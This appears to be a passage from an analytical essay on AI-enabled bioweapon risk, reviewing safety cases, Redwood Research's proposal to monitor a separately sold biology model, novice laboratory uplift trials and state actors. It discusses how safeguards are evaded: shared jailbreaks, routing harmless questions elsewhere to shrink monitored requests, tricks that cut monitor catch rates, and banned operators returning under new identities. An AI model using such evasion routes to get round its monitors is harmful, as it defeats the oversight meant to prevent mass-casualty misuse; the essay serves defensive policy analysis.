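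The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are. If their mean patience were 1,000 days instead of 60, safeguards that add 60 days would reduce the share who persist only from 96% to 90%. Aum was that kind of attacker, since it tried one biological agent in 1990, turned to another in 1992 and went back to the first in 1993, although every attempt had failed. Bleek counts only one other known case in which anyone outside a government tried to make a biological weapon and spread it as an aerosol, so experts who estimate f(t) have almost no data.

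### Where the assumptions are weakest

Clymer and colleagues say they use a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose figures that err on the safe side.

One doubtful input is how many answers a novice can use in a day. In the example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three a day, and the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. Someone who found a jailbreak would then get at most three useful answers before the next update. Novices in the laboratory trial sent nearly eight times as many prompts a day. Most of those prompts would have been harmless on their own, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but three answers a day seems low for someone who is stuck.

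In the uplift model, attempts are also independent, but one person can publish a jailbreak that saves everybody else the work, and E(r) then drops sharply for everyone at once. The team simulated this by assuming that the safeguards suddenly stopped working against everyone. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that always repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary and would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

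In the invented example, the work takes 40 days, so nobody who started after the jailbreak appeared could finish within a month, but somebody who had already done ten days of the work could. If a better AI model cut the work to 20 days, even a newcomer could finish with about ten days left.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier in under three weeks, which suggests that a developer can act within a month when it knows about a problem. But the safety case also depends on the safeguards staying on, and the filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations did not stay on.

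Clymer and colleagues' example includes a measure that raises attackers' costs without charging customers. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. This could keep novices from getting cheap jailbreaks, although a seller can sell the same jailbreak to both the developer and a novice.

The assumption that AI affects risk only by saving time leaves out two possibilities. A novice may give up for fear of arrest, so bans and reports to the police may deter more misuse than the added days alone would. But an AI model might also supply an idea that the novice would never have found, however long they worked.

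The most important limit, which the team acknowledges, is that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. Getting five answers past a filter may take only hours, even if getting 900 would take months. A ban after the fifth answer adds no time, because the attacker no longer needs the account. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks that unfold too quickly for a developer to respond as an open problem.

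### Catching the abuser instead of refusing every request

If an attacker does need many answers, a provider can tolerate a filter that usually fails. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, bases a proposal on this idea and assumes models are no harder to jailbreak than Claude 2 and GPT-4 were.

The developer first removes biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its general model. It then trains a copy on the removed material and sells access to it separately. Customers have to prove who they are, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price. The copy also has ordinary refusal training, but the plan doesn't depend on it. Several monitoring models, which differ in their training or in how much of the conversation they receive, score each request and answer. Biologists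 then read the most suspicious 0.1% to 1% of these exchanges. The developer permanently bans anyone caught seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the system, and refers suspected terrorists to the FBI.

The higher price does little to deter an attacker, since it raises the bill for 900 requests from $108 to $540. It is meant to pay for monitoring and to discourage people from using the biology model when they don't need it. Suppose customers send a million requests a day at 12 cents each before the surcharge. The extra 48 cents per request brings in $480,000 a day. If a biologist costs $100 an hour and takes five minutes to read a request, reading 1% of them costs about $83,000 a day. This would take about a hundred biologists, and recruiting them might be harder than paying them.

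Redwood Research calculates the chance of catching an abuser before they finish as

1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is the chance that the provider catches any one request and n is the number of requests the abuser needs. With q at 5% and n at 100, the result is 99.4%. The table extends the calculation to smaller numbers of requests.

| Requests needed | Chance of catching the abuser if q is 5% | Value of q needed for a 99% chance |
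|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |

Redwood Research assumes that an attacker needs at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. It admits in a footnote that 1 to 30 might be enough if the model occasionally gave a really good answer. It doubts that such answers would help much with bioterrorism, but says this may be the crucial question. The table supports this, because a mediocre monitor is enough if the attacker needs 100 requests, but if the attacker needs only one, the provider needs the near-perfect filter that the proposal was meant to avoid.

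The 900 prompts from the laboratory trial support Redwood Research's assumption, at least for novices. That is too few to trigger a rate limit but plenty for a monitor to detect misuse. An abuser could still ask the harmless questions elsewhere and send only the dangerous ones to the monitored model, so n might be much smaller than the total number of prompts.

The formula also assumes that each request is an independent chance to catch the abuser. Suppose half of all abusers know a trick that cuts q to 0.1%, while the provider catches 9.9% of the others' requests. The average is still 5%, but over 100 requests the provider would catch only about 55% of abusers, including fewer than one in ten of those who know the trick. Redwood Research specifies that the 5% should apply even against a competent adversary, and varies the monitors so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all. It would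 test this by asking red teams of biologists and AI experts to make about 50 varied requests without being caught.

If 200 people tried, about one would get through at a 99.4% catch rate. To address this, Redwood Research suggests that the provider shut down the biology service or make it much more reliable whenever more than three FBI investigations into suspected weapon-building are open. This works only if the person who gets through isn't among the first to try.

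It proposes similar controls for cybercrime, where far more failures are acceptable. It estimates that limiting malicious requests to 100,000 might keep the damage below $100 million, or an average of $1,000 a request.

The proposal still relies on judging content, since the monitors and the biologists both assess what the text means. The content filter can be mediocre because misusers also face the threat of a ban and prosecution. That threat is weaker against someone who uses a stolen account or another person's passport, or who lives where the FBI can't reach. The threat also worries honest people. A vaccine researcher whose work keeps attracting the auditors' attention may prefer a competitor that doesn't report customers to the police, so a competitor could profit by being lax.

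Clymer and colleagues question whether removing training data works, because dangerous knowledge often also has legitimate uses. Redwood Research acknowledges that its plan does nothing about open-weight models, which matters more as the gap between those models and the best hosted ones shrinks to months. The number of answers a misuser needs, n, may not stay in the hundreds. An AI model with more knowledge than human experts might give in three answers the help that now takes three hundred.

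Providers have adopted much of Redwood Research's plan in their trusted-access programmes for biology. Anthropic sends flagged questions to a weaker model, which is one of the plan's optional measures.

### Do AI models help novices in the laboratory?

All these calculations depend on how much an AI model helps. A randomised trial can measure that directly by comparing novices who have a model without safeguards with novices who have only the internet.

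Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants could search the web and watch videos. The only teaching was safety training and a short course on using AI models.

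Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and pooling the task results gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

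The AI group also finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. In the invented example, saving six days would raise the number of novices who persist by about a tenth. Safeguards that took a week to get past would cancel that increase.

The benefit is much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models got over 17% of hard biology problems right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

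A reanalysis published in November casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that beginners lack practical skill that no text can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task that required joining pieces of DNA. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

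The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. If all 60 participants had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Still, AI models often gave the participants wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

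The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the AI models on sale now. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that did the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND, argues more broadly in Jia, Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) had already claimed that models could guide a motivated user to develop a biological weapon. The trial that summer gives that claim little support, at least for beginners with eight weeks. Some evidence from 2026 also suggests that models remain limited. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI models getting better at biology questions but still struggling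 to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from start to finish.

A newer trial better tests whether releasing a model adds to the danger, but it was too small to be conclusive. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the results weren't statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

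Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't raise the risk of an attack in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial would mean, and they associated it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Besides wanting to kill, an attacker has to obtain materials, avoid detection and spread the agent, and Aum struggled with several of these.

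### Experts and states

Novices gain the most from basic instruction, but their chance of success starts near zero. Raising one expert's chance from 20% to 30% would add about as much expected harm as raising eleven novices' chances from 0.1% to 1%. An expert also needs fewer answers, knows which ones matter, and can describe the work in the language of legitimate research. Clymer and colleagues assume in their safety case that the AI model can raise the risk only by helping novices, so the case doesn't cover experts.

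Anthropic used to rely on a similar assumption. It reports that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. In a recent 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

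Bans hardly slow such institutions down. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that had handled the chikungunya grant application, the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform using subscriptions under new identities. If the people running a programme would tolerate an average of 1,000 days of delay before giving up, a ban that delays them by five days reduces the chance that they will continue by about 0.5%. A price increase deters a state laboratory even less.

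Filters can reduce how much help a state gets, as they apparently did for the bird-flu researcher who used only Anthropic's weakest models. But a state can hire its own experts, run an open-weight model on its own computers or send the refused questions to another company. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that reaches a similar conclusion, that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but governments mostly have to deter a state programme by other means.

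Better defences against disease would help against both. In the uplift model, vaccines, early detection and protective equipment reduce D, the damage from a successful attack, no matter who carries it out or which AI model they used. Providers can help by sharing what they learn, as Anthropic did when it gave its chikungunya findings to governments and other AI companies.
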